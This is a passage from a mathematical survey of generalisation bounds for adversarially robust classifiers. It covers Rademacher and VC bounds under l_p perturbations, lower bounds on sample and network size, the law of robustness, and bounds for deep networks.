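The ordinary complexity depends on the images, and for p = 1 it contains a logarithm of d. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.0187W, so an attack that adds 0.00007W raises that bound by about 0.4%.

Awasthi and colleagues improve this part of the bound too. The standard bound for p = 1 uses the largest pixel value anywhere in the training set. Theirs takes each pixel position, computes the square root of the sum of its squared values over the m images, and uses the largest result:

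$$\mathfrak R_S(F)\le\frac{W\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}}{m}\,\max_k\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m x_{ik}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If each pixel is bright in only 1% of the images and black in the rest, this bound is a tenth of the standard one.

For p between 1 and 2, the older bound takes the norm of each image first and then combines these norms. Awasthi and colleagues first take the norm of each pixel position across the images, which never gives a larger result. For an artificial dataset of 3,072 images, each with a single white pixel in a different position, the older bound is about 96W/m and the new one about 9.8W/m when p = 4/3 (so q = 4). The two bounds are equal at p = 2. The attack term does not depend on the images, so it is the same in both bounds.

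### Other pairs of norms

The proof uses the l-infinity attack only through ‖w‖₁, the dual norm. Awasthi and colleagues therefore extend it to l_r attacks by putting the dual norm ‖w‖_{r\*} in its place, where 1/r + 1/r\* = 1. The theorem becomes

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S(F),\frac{\varepsilon W D}{2\sqrt{2m}}\Big\}\le\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\le\mathfrak R_S(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W D}{2\sqrt m},\qquad D=\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big).$$

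D is the largest dual norm that a weight vector with l_p norm 1 can have. Equal weights on all pixels reach this maximum if p > r\*, and a single non-zero weight reaches it otherwise. The dimension factor therefore disappears exactly when p ≤ r\*, or equivalently 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1.

| Attack norm | D for p = 1 | D for p = 2 | D for p = ∞ | No dimension factor if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 (r = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
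| l2 (r = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d | p ≤ 2 |
| l4 (r = 4) | 1 | d^{1/4} | d^{3/4} | p ≤ 4/3 |
| l-infinity (r = ∞) | 1 | √d | d | p = 1 |

The l-infinity attack is the most demanding, since any p above 1 introduces a factor that is a power of d. At realistic dimensions, however, this factor is small when p is only slightly above 1. With p = 1.1, it is d^{1/11}, which is about 2.1 for CIFAR-10.

Awasthi and colleagues recommend penalising an l_p norm of the weights during training, with p between 1 and r\*. For an l-infinity attack this means an l1 penalty, which also reduced the gap in the MNIST experiments of Yin and colleagues. The theorem supports this recommendation only for the attack term. It does not guarantee low adversarial risk, because a strict l1 limit may exclude every classifier that fits the training images well.

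### More than two classes

A linear classifier for K classes has a weight vector w_k for each class. To make class k overtake the correct class y, the attacker has to change the difference between their scores, which is a linear score with weights w_y − w_k. The adversarial margin is therefore

$$\rho_\varepsilon(f;x,y)=\min_{k\ne y}\Big(\langle w_y-w_k,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1\Big).$$

Because the formula is exact, we can compute a linear classifier's adversarial training error without PGD, and the first term of the bound needs no certificate.

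Suppose that every w_k has l_p norm at most W. The argument of Yin and colleagues shows that, for a fixed γ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ, all such classifiers satisfy

$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\frac{4WK}{\gamma}\Big[\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\,d^{1/q}}{\sqrt m}+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_q\Big]+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

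Their theorem states the constant as 2WK/γ, but the proof gives 4WK/γ. The proof bounds the complexity of the losses by 2WK/γ times the bracketed term, and the general theorem then doubles the complexity.

The attack term grows as K^{3/2}. A factor of K comes from the minimum over rival classes, because the proof adds up K separate complexities. The remaining √K comes from splitting the training images by true class, because the attack's effect depends on that class. The term also gains a factor of 2 because w_y − w_k can have norm 2W.

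For CIFAR-10 with K = 10, p = 2 and W = γ = 1, the attack term is 0.98, so the bound is nearly vacuous even before adding the term that depends on the images. The corresponding attack term for two classes is 0.0078. With p = 1, the ten-class term drops to 0.018.

At least part of the growth with K comes from the proof. Without an attack, the complexity term in Yin and colleagues' bound is 4KW/(γm) times the average of ‖Σσ_i x_i‖_q, where the sum runs over all images. Setting ε = 0 in the adversarial bound does not recover this term, because the adversarial bound still sums a separate average for each class. If p = 2, the classes are equally large and the images have similar l2 norms, the usual estimate of that sum is √K times the estimate of the single average over all images. Yin and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for the multiclass case, and they claim the dimension dependence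 there only for their upper bound.

### Why the VC dimension does not rise

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of correct and wrong answers. Two-class linear classifiers without a constant term have VC dimension d. Under attack, an answer counts as correct only if no allowed perturbation changes it. Yin and colleagues report a result of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. This appears at first to conflict with the growth of the Rademacher complexity under attack by a term of order √d.

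A short argument shows why the VC dimension stays put. Take any d + 1 labelled examples. The vectors y_i x_i have only d coordinates, so there are numbers a_i, not all zero, with Σa_i y_i x_i = 0. Choose their signs so that Σa_i ≥ 0, which makes at least one a_i positive. Now suppose that some w withstands the attack on the examples with positive a_i and fails on those with negative a_i. The margins y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ exceed ε‖w‖₁ on the first group and are at most ε‖w‖₁ on the second, so

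$$0=\sum_i a_i\,y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\;>\;\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i a_i\;\ge\;0,$$

which is impossible. No set of d + 1 examples can therefore show every pattern, with or without an attack.

The two results are compatible because the VC dimension, which the attack does not change, already counts all d weights. Even when ε = 0, it gives bounds on the gap of order √(d/m), ignoring logarithms, or about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, Rademacher complexity can be much smaller because it depends on the norms of the weights and images. For p = 2, the attack adds at most εW√(d/m)/2 to the Rademacher complexity, which has the same dependence on d and m as the VC bound.

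The two measures also describe different things. Doubling every weight doubles the Rademacher complexity of the margins but changes no prediction, so the classifier errs on the same images under attack. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues applies to the complexity of the margins, and does not by itself give a lower bound on the robust generalisation gap, which counts errors. Yin and colleagues object that the VC result cannot explain why robust generalisation is hard in experiments. This is fair, because a bound that ignores ε cannot predict its effect.

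For two classes, one can avoid the power of d in the attack term altogether. The adversarial error of w is the probability that its ordinary margin is at most ε‖w‖₁. If this threshold were a fixed number t, the ordinary margin theorem would apply with the loss shifted by t, and shifting the loss leaves the complexity bound unchanged. The threshold varies with w, but it always lies between 0 and εWd^{1/q}. It is enough to apply the theorem at multiples of γ/2 up to that limit, which requires N = ⌈2εWd^{1/q}/γ⌉ values, and to round each classifier's threshold up to the next one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then satisfies

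$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\frac4\gamma\,\mathfrak R_S(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In this bound, the attack's contribution depends on d only through ln N, but the ordinary complexity has a factor of 4 instead of 2. A finer grid brings this factor as close to 2 as desired.

For p = 2, W = γ = 1, m = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.01, the attack adds 0.8 percentage points to the bound based on the complexity of the adversarial margins at d = 3,072, and 5.4 points for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. In the bound that uses the grid, the last term rises by 0.3 and 0.6 points respectively. The polynomial growth is unavoidable for the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial margins, but a bound on the adversarial risk of a two-class linear classifier does not have to include this growth. Both bounds still contain the ordinary complexity, which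 for p = 2 can still grow like √d through the size of the images.

The grid argument works because an attack on a linear classifier subtracts the same amount from every margin. In a deep network, the loss of margin differs from image to image, so a single threshold per classifier can't describe the loss. Yin and colleagues extend the √d lower bound to the complexity of deep networks by using the fact that these networks can behave like linear classifiers.

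## Lower bounds on data and network size

The √d in the lower bound of Yin and colleagues describes a whole class of classifiers and may not apply to the classifier a learner returns. Proving that learning itself gets harder as d grows requires a distribution on which every learner fails if it has too few examples.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data distribution for l-infinity attacks in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has l2 norm √d, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise level is σ = c d^{1/4} for a small constant c, so in high dimension the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

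A single example (x, y) is still enough for ordinary accuracy, since the linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error of at most 1% with high probability. On a fresh example, the contributions of θ to the margin add up to d, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a term of order σ²√d = c²d, which is smaller than d when c is small.

These weights consist mostly of noise, and an l-infinity attacker can exploit every one of them. Their l1 norm is about 0.8σd, so the attack lowers the margin by about 0.8εσd. This reduction exceeds the signal d once ε is above about 1.25/σ, which is of order d^{−1/4}. Averaging y_i x_i over m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m, so the reduction stays below the signal once m is at least of order ε²σ² = c²ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε between d^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples brings the adversarial risk of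 the classifier with these averaged weights down to 1%.

No other learner can do much better. If θ has independent standard Gaussian entries, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected adversarial risk of at least

$$\frac12\Pr\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{\sigma^2+m}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\Big],$$

where v is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The proof starts from what the training set reveals about θ. The best estimate of θ is a vector z whose entries have standard deviation √(m/(σ²+m)). If no entry of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the training set, the two classes then have the same distribution, and every classifier errs on half of the examples on average. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and does not have to know the classifier.

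The largest of d standard Gaussian variables is about √(2 ln d). The adversarial risk therefore stays near one half as long as m is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d. This threshold matches the upper bound except for the logarithm, so in this model the growth with dimension is inherent to the learning problem.

The √d, however, comes from the noise level σ, which Schmidt and colleagues increase with d. Extra coordinates make the ordinary task easier, and the added noise offsets this so that the task stays just solvable with one example. The formula depends on m/σ², and d itself enters only through a logarithm, so if σ stayed fixed, the number of examples needed for robustness would not grow with d.

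The result also describes only an asymptotic rate of growth and cannot account for the gap measured on CIFAR-10. With ε = 1/4 and σ = d^{1/4}, the lower bound on the risk is practically zero at d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, even for a single training example. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the bound rules out learning from one example but not from two.

The margin bound for linear classifiers gives the correct rate here. Among weight vectors of l2 norm 1, the vector θ/√d has adversarial margins of at least √d/2 on nearly all examples when ε ≤ 1/4 and d is large, so one can set γ = √d/2. The inputs have l2 norm about σ√d. They then contribute about 4σ/√m to the complexity part of the bound, and the attack contributes at most 2ε/√m. Both terms are small once m is a large multiple of √d. But the term 4σ/√m remains when there is no attack, even though one example is then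 enough. In this model the Rademacher bound is therefore accurate for the robust task, apart from constants and a logarithm, but far too loose for the ordinary task.

### The Bernoulli model

In a second distribution from the same paper, the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the type of classifier. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1, and θ is an unknown list of d signs. Coordinate k equals yθ_k with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ = c d^{−1/4}, and −yθ_k otherwise. As before, one example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

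Linear classifiers are vulnerable to attack here. With weights θ, the average margin is 2τd and the attack removes εd, so the attack overcomes the average margin once ε exceeds 2τ. This threshold shrinks as d grows. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier achieves a small adversarial risk for ε above 3τ. For smaller ε, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d/ln d examples to bring the risk clearly below one half. When ε is comparable to τ, this bound is again about √d, up to the logarithm.

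A classifier that replaces every coordinate by its sign before computing the linear score avoids the need for extra data. An attack with ε < 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that is +1 or −1, so taking signs recovers the original input. With weights from a single example, this classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 1% for every ε below 1. The lower bound for linear classifiers therefore does not extend to all classifiers, unlike the bound in the Gaussian model, which covers every learner.

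MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. In experiments from 2018, a fixed thresholding layer considerably reduced the number of MNIST images a network needed to reach a given adversarial accuracy, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than adversarial accuracy did. Newer experiments by Luo and colleagues with generated images suggest that extra data usually, but not always, helps on CIFAR-10.

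### Unlabelled data

The lower bound in the Gaussian model counts labelled examples, and images without labels are cheaper. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a simple observation. If a classifier h gives an altered input x′ the wrong label, then either its prediction changed between x and x′ or it was already wrong at x. Hence

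$$\tilde R(h)\le\Pr\big[h(x')\ne h(x)\text{ for some allowed }x'\big]+R(h).$$

The first term contains no labels, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled data. The second is the ordinary risk.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model, one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones bring the adversarial risk down to 1%, provided that ε ≤ 1/2, σ is at most of order d^{1/4} and d is large. The inputs have variance d + σ² along θ and only σ² in every perpendicular direction. The direction in which the unlabelled data vary most is therefore close to θ, and the labelled example shows which way along it the positive class lies. They report that Uesato and colleagues independently proved that self-training, in which a first classifier labels the remaining data and a second one learns from the result, also works in this model.

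This needs fewer labels but more data, on the order of d unlabelled examples where on the order of √d labelled ones would have been enough. Unlabelled examples also cannot reduce the total below the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, since a learner with labelled data could always ignore the labels.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs form two clusters visible without labels, and that the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The general inequality needs neither assumption, but its first term is a probability over the whole distribution. Estimating that probability from a finite sample requires its own generalisation bound, which involves the same maximisation over a d-dimensional box. Unlabelled data can increase m, but the bound still depends on d.

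### Learners that leave the class

Without an attacker, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can succeed on every distribution by choosing the member of the class with the fewest training errors. This guarantee can fail under attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner restricted to returning a member of the class can learn robustly, however many examples it sees.

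The core of the argument requires only 3m inputs whose perturbation boxes do not overlap. Each classifier in the class labels one point in each of m boxes −1 and everything else +1. No two classifiers label the same point −1, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1. But each classifier is vulnerable in m boxes, since the attacker can move an input to the point labelled −1.

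Suppose that the true label is always +1 and that the data come with equal probability from the 2m boxes in which one particular classifier is safe. After m examples, at least m of these boxes remain unseen. The learner must return a classifier that is vulnerable in m boxes, and it cannot distinguish the unseen boxes that can contain data from the m boxes that never do. On average, at least m/2 of the vulnerable boxes are among the 2m that can contain data, so the adversarial risk averages at least 1/4, although a classifier in the class has risk zero. The risk therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which is how Montasser and colleagues state the result.

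A majority vote of any three classifiers solves this example. At most one classifier labels any given point −1, so the vote labels every point +1 and makes no errors under attack. The vote is not in the class, and theorists call a learner that may return such a function improper. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension v and every kind of perturbation, but their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in v.

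Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, improved this to a linear bound. If some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, a majority vote has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an adversarial risk of at most a constant times

$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Each voter is a classifier chosen from the class to minimise adversarial training error on a different random resample of the training set. The attacker must find one perturbation that fools at least half the voters. A single voter may be vulnerable somewhere in almost every box, but Montasser shows that even the worst point in a typical box fools only a small fraction of the voters. The number of voters is of the order of the dual VC dimension, which is comparable to v for linear classifiers but exponential in v for some other classes. He also proves that, for some of these other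 classes, fewer training runs are not enough, however large the training set.

Adversarial training is a proper learner in this sense, because it returns a single network from its class. A guarantee for it therefore cannot depend only on the ordinary VC dimension. A valid bound must use some property of the worst-case losses, such as the norms of the weights. This failure does not depend on input dimension, since the construction works even when each input is a single number. The construction uses classifiers designed to single out isolated points, so it does not show that practical networks fail in this way. The failure cannot occur for linear classifiers, because the attack leaves their VC dimension unchanged.

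The new guarantee for majority votes contains neither ε nor a norm, but it is too weak for deep networks. A network with ten million weights has a VC dimension v of at least that order, so with m training examples, the ratio v/m is at least around 200 for CIFAR-10.

### How many weights robustness needs

A learner can also fail because no network of the chosen size is robust. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study two classes of inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. Inputs from different classes are at least 2s apart in the norm that limits the attack, either l2 or l-infinity. The networks are ReLU networks, whose neurons output their linear score if it is positive and zero otherwise. If ε < s/2, such a network with about md weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can reach zero adversarial error on m training examples.

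Robustness on new data can require far more weights than robustness on the training data. For any ε that is a fixed fraction of s, Li and colleagues construct two linearly separable classes for which every network with fewer than about (2s)^{−(d−1)/6} weights has an adversarial risk above a positive constant. They assume that the distribution is balanced, so no region has much less probability than it would under a uniform distribution over the two classes.

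For the l-infinity case, the construction places inputs on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with a spacing of at least 2s, and gives every grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate encodes this label by lying slightly above or below 1/2. A linear classifier can recover the label from this coordinate, but the attacker can reset it to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier must then infer the label from the grid position alone, and a small network cannot store so many arbitrary labels.

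The classes are well separated as sets, but the gap that the linear classifier uses is narrower than the attack radius. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may stem from the limited expressive power of practical networks. In their construction, however, the learner needs exponentially many examples as well as a larger network, because a training set gives the labels of at most m grid points and robust predictions on the others are no better than chance. Similarly, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that, even without an attacker, generalisation on some distributions takes more training examples than the number of weights needed to represent the distribution.

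Images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension k. For l-infinity attacks on inputs that lie on such a surface, Li and colleagues replace the exponent d in their upper bound with one of order k ln d. This upper bound assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, but attacks on individual pixels normally leave it. Their lower bound remains exponential in k, but it is weak at realistic values. With k = 10, an estimate they cite for MNIST, it drops below one weight once s exceeds 0.056, and the usual attack radius on MNIST is 0.3.

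### The law of robustness

Another line of work measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a network f, written Lip(f), which is the largest change in its output per unit of l2 distance between inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider labels between −1 and 1 that contain random noise of variance ν². Let p be the number of weights. With high probability, every network in the class whose mean squared training error is at most ν² − β satisfies

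$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\beta}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{md}{p}},$$

where the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithms. A network with about as many weights as examples can therefore fit the noise only with a Lipschitz constant of order √d. To keep the constant bounded as d grows, it needs about md weights.

The weights can be at most polynomially large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional unit sphere. The proof combines this property with the counting argument for finite classes. Suppose the labels are random signs. By isoperimetry, a fixed f takes at least one of the values +1 and −1 with probability at most about exp(−d/Lip(f)²), so it fits all m labels with probability at most about exp(−md/Lip(f)²). A class with p weights behaves like a finite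 class of N functions with ln N of order p. If p is much smaller than md/Lip(f)², probably no member of the class fits the labels.

This law concerns l2 distance, and Bubeck and Sellke only say they believe a version holds for l-infinity. The same lower bound does carry over, because the largest change in f per unit of l-infinity distance is at least Lip(f). But this largest change can be up to √d times Lip(f), and the law does not determine whether that factor appears.

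The law also concerns networks whose training error is below the noise level, so stopping training early can avoid it. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke used the law to estimate that robust networks for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 billion weights, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. They used a guessed effective dimension instead of the number of pixels and called the estimate highly speculative.

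The factor d requires isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that on general distributions, on the order of m weights may be enough. For arbitrary bounded inputs, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to order m^{1/d}. The following table applies the results on network size and smoothness to CIFAR-10's values of m and d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

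| Result | Norm | Assumptions about the data | m = 50,000, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero adversarial training error | l2 or l-infinity | Classes at least 2s apart | 150 million weights suffice |
| Low adversarial risk | l2 or l-infinity | Balanced, with arbitrary labels on a grid | 10^512 weights needed if 2s = 0.1 |
| Law of robustness | l2 | Isoperimetry and noisy labels | 150 million weights needed for a bounded Lipschitz constant |
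| Law for arbitrary distributions | l2 | Bounded inputs and noisy labels | Lipschitz constant at least 1.004 |

The second row cannot apply to photographs, because some networks of ordinary size classify most CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. The last row imposes almost no restriction.

Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address it for l2 attacks and squared loss. An attack of radius ε changes the output of f by at most ε Lip(f). If E is the ordinary mean squared error on the training set, the adversarial one is therefore at most (√E + ε Lip(f))². On fresh data the error is at least ν², because no predictor can anticipate the noise. The robust generalisation gap is thus at least

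$$\nu^2-\big(\sqrt E+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\big)^2.$$

A smooth network that fits the noise must have a gap, but the bound is largest at ε = 0, where it describes ordinary overfitting.

For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, More and colleagues also prove that the attack at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the losses, for any ε. The highest and lowest values of such a function within distance ε of x are functions of x with the same Lipschitz constant, so the attack hardly enlarges the class. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is therefore of order m^{1/d}, as it is without an attack. The dimension enters through the ordinary complexity of this very large class, and the bound does not depend on the number of weights.

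Restricting the analysis to functions with a small adversarial loss gives a bound that does depend on ε. This bound applies only if β exceeds 2C m^{−1/d} plus two further terms, where C depends on d. For CIFAR-10, m^{−1/d} is about 0.996 and β is at most 1, so C would have to be about one half or smaller, but the covering argument gives a much larger value. Even reducing m^{−1/d} to 0.1 would take 10^3072 training images.

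## Covering-number and Rademacher bounds for deep networks

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a formula, and the attack lowers every margin by the same amount. In a deep network, the worst perturbation depends on the image and on the weights of every layer, and nobody has a usable formula for it. The standard proofs for networks treat the training images as fixed, so they don't apply directly when the perturbed images change with the weights.

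A covering-number proof groups together networks that give nearly the same scores on the m training images. Suppose each image is a single pixel, the only training image has value 0.5, and there are two networks. The first network's margin is 1 at every brightness. The second's is 1 up to 0.5, then falls steeply to −1 at 0.6. The two networks agree on the training image, so one function covers both. But an attack with ε = 0.1 leaves the first network's margin at 1 and lowers the second's to −1, a difference the cover does not capture.

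Depth adds a second difficulty. The usual proofs proceed layer by layer. They replace the first layer's possible weight matrices with a finite set, treat the resulting outputs on the training images as fixed inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process for later layers. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this recursion fails under attack because the attacked image entering the first layer depends on the weights of all later layers, so the inputs to a layer are not yet fixed when the proof reaches it. Proofs that instead remove the last layer and bound the rest have the same problem, because the worst perturbation for the first L − 1 layers usually differs from the worst one for all L.

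### The direct route through the Lipschitz constant

One can avoid both difficulties by never evaluating the network on attacked images. Let Λ be the network's l-infinity Lipschitz constant, the most that any class score can change per unit of l-infinity distance between inputs. An attack can lower the correct score by at most Λε and raise a rival score by at most Λε. With ρ₀ for the ordinary margin, this gives

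$$\rho_\varepsilon(f;x,y)\ \ge\ \rho_0(f;x,y)-2\Lambda\varepsilon .$$

An attack can therefore succeed only on examples whose ordinary margin is at most 2Λε. As for linear classifiers with a fixed threshold, shifting the loss in the ordinary margin theorem by 2Λε bounds the probability of such an example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class with Lipschitz constant at most Λ satisfies

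$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\#\{i:\rho_0(f;x_i,y_i)\le 2\Lambda\varepsilon+\gamma\}+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R_S(M_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where M_F is the class of ordinary margins. Any complexity bound from the theory without attacks can be inserted here. If Λ differs between networks, the grid of thresholds used for linear classifiers handles this at the cost of a logarithm and a slightly larger constant.

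The attack now appears only in the first term, which counts training images with a small ordinary margin, whether or not an attack can overcome it. In the four-pixel toy classifier, each score is the sum of two pixels, so Λ = 2, and the estimated loss of margin at ε = 0.1 is 0.4, which is exact. Adding the total brightness of the image to both scores changes no margin, with or without an attack, but it raises Λ to 6 and the estimate to 1.2. The first term can therefore be 1 for a classifier whose adversarial training error is 0. The direct route bounds the adversarial risk but not the robust generalisation gap.

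For a deep network, Λ is itself hard to compute, and one has to use an upper limit. The layer-by-layer argument of Balda and colleagues gives the product of the (1,∞)-norms of all layers. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, use the limit

$$\Lambda\le\sqrt{h_1}\,\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}\prod_{l=2}^L s_l .$$

Here h₁ is the number of neurons in the first layer and s_l is the spectral norm of layer l, the most it can stretch an l2 length. An attack changes each first-layer neuron by at most ε‖W₁‖_{1,∞}, so it moves the vector of h₁ outputs by at most √h₁ ε‖W₁‖_{1,∞} in l2 distance. The later layers stretch this distance by at most the product of their spectral norms. A third limit, √d times the product of all L spectral norms, comes from converting the attack's l∞ bound to an l2 bound at the input.

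All three limits are valid for activation functions with slope at most 1, so one can use the smallest. But each can overshoot at every layer, because the perturbation that one layer amplifies most need not be the one the next layer amplifies most. An overestimate by a factor of 2 per layer becomes a factor of 1,024 after ten layers. Even the exact Λ can be too large, since it reflects the steepest point in the entire input space, which may be far from every image.

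These problems come from the networks and the estimates of Λ, since the inequality itself can be nearly as good as possible. For example, suppose the score of each class is minus the l-infinity distance to the nearest training image of that class. These scores have Λ = 1, and the margin of a training image is its distance to the nearest training image of another class. The first term is then zero if every margin exceeds 2ε + γ, which is barely stronger than requiring that the perturbation boxes around training images of different classes do not overlap.

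### A lower bound of order √d

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a complexity bound in 2017 that one could insert into the direct route. As Yin and colleagues restate it for two classes, networks with spectral norms at most s_l satisfy

$$\mathfrak R_S(F)\le\frac4{m^{3/2}}+\frac{26\,\ln m\,\ln(2h_{\max})}{m}\,\|X\|_F\prod_{l=1}^L s_l\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\big(b_l/s_l\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here h_max is the largest of d and the layer widths, and b_l bounds the (2,1)-norm of layer l, which is the sum of the l2 norms of its neurons' weight vectors. The dimension d appears explicitly only inside a logarithm.

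For the adversarial margins of all networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r, Yin and colleagues prove that, for some constant c > 0,

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\ \ge\ c\,r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{m}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dm}\Big).$$

This follows because a ReLU network can represent a linear classifier. Two first-layer neurons have weights w and −w, the middle layers pass their outputs through unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. The score is then ⟨w, x⟩, and the product of the spectral norms is 2‖w‖₂. The class therefore contains every linear classifier with l2 norm at most r/2, so the lower bound for linear classifiers with p = 2 applies. With this argument, c can be about 0.09.

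These imitating networks also have small (2,1)-norms, so the extra limits b_l in the ordinary bound would not exclude them. Limiting the l1 norms in the first layer would exclude them, just as it removes the √d factor for linear classifiers.

If the images have a fixed l2 norm, an attack turns the logarithm of d in the ordinary formula into a factor of √d. If pixels range between 0 and 1, √d can also enter the ordinary formula, through ‖X‖_F. For CIFAR-10 with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the ordinary term in the lower bound is 0.124cr and the attack term is 0.0078cr, so the attack adds about 6%.

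The ordinary bound is also far too large to be useful at this sample size. No score can exceed the product of the spectral norms times the l2 norm of the image, so the complexity is at most ‖X‖_F/√m times the product of the spectral norms. For m = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the formula gives at least 11 times this trivial limit, and at least 31 times for a network with two layers. The formula can be used to study how complexity scales with norms, but not to estimate the generalisation gap of a CIFAR-10 network.

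### Surrogate losses

Khim and Loh (2018) and Yin et al. (2018) avoided the maximisation over perturbations by bounding a simpler surrogate loss that is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. This also bounds the adversarial risk. Like the direct route, it does not bound the robust generalisation gap, because the surrogate's training error can be much larger than the adversarial training error.

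Khim and Loh's surrogate is the tree transform. A neuron in the first layer affects the score along many paths through the later layers, and the tree transform allows the attacker to choose a separate perturbation for each path. On a single path the best choice has a formula: it shifts the first-layer neuron by ε times the l1 norm of its weights, up or down according to the signs along the path. For two-class networks, the attack then contributes at most

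$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln2}+1}{\sqrt m}\,\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_{1,\infty}$$

to the Rademacher complexity of the surrogate, with no explicit d.

The tree transform makes the attacker too strong. Suppose two neurons compute the same sum and enter the score with weights +1 and −1. They cancel for every image, so no real perturbation can change the score through them. In the tree, however, the attacker can change the score by brightening the image for one neuron and darkening it for the other. Mustafa and colleagues object that this overestimate grows exponentially with depth and can make the bound vacuous. The tree transform still does at least as well as the direct route with the product of (1,∞)-norms as Λ, because this product also limits how far the attacker can move a score in the tree.

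Yin and colleagues use a surrogate that Raghunathan and co-authors designed for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Bounding the change in the score amounts to choosing whether to raise or lower each pixel, and whether each neuron is active, to maximise a sum of products. Trying all combinations is infeasible. The surrogate replaces these two-way choices with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which can be solved efficiently. The program's optimum is never below the true maximum.

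The resulting bound contains an ordinary complexity term like that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and an attack term of

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt m},$$

where b₁ limits the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights and b₂ limits the (2,1)-norm of the second layer. The attack term has no explicit d, but b₁ can grow with d. Take 100 hidden neurons whose weight vectors each have l2 norm 1. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the attack term is 0.028b₂/γ if each neuron uses a single pixel value and 1.56b₂/γ if each spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072.

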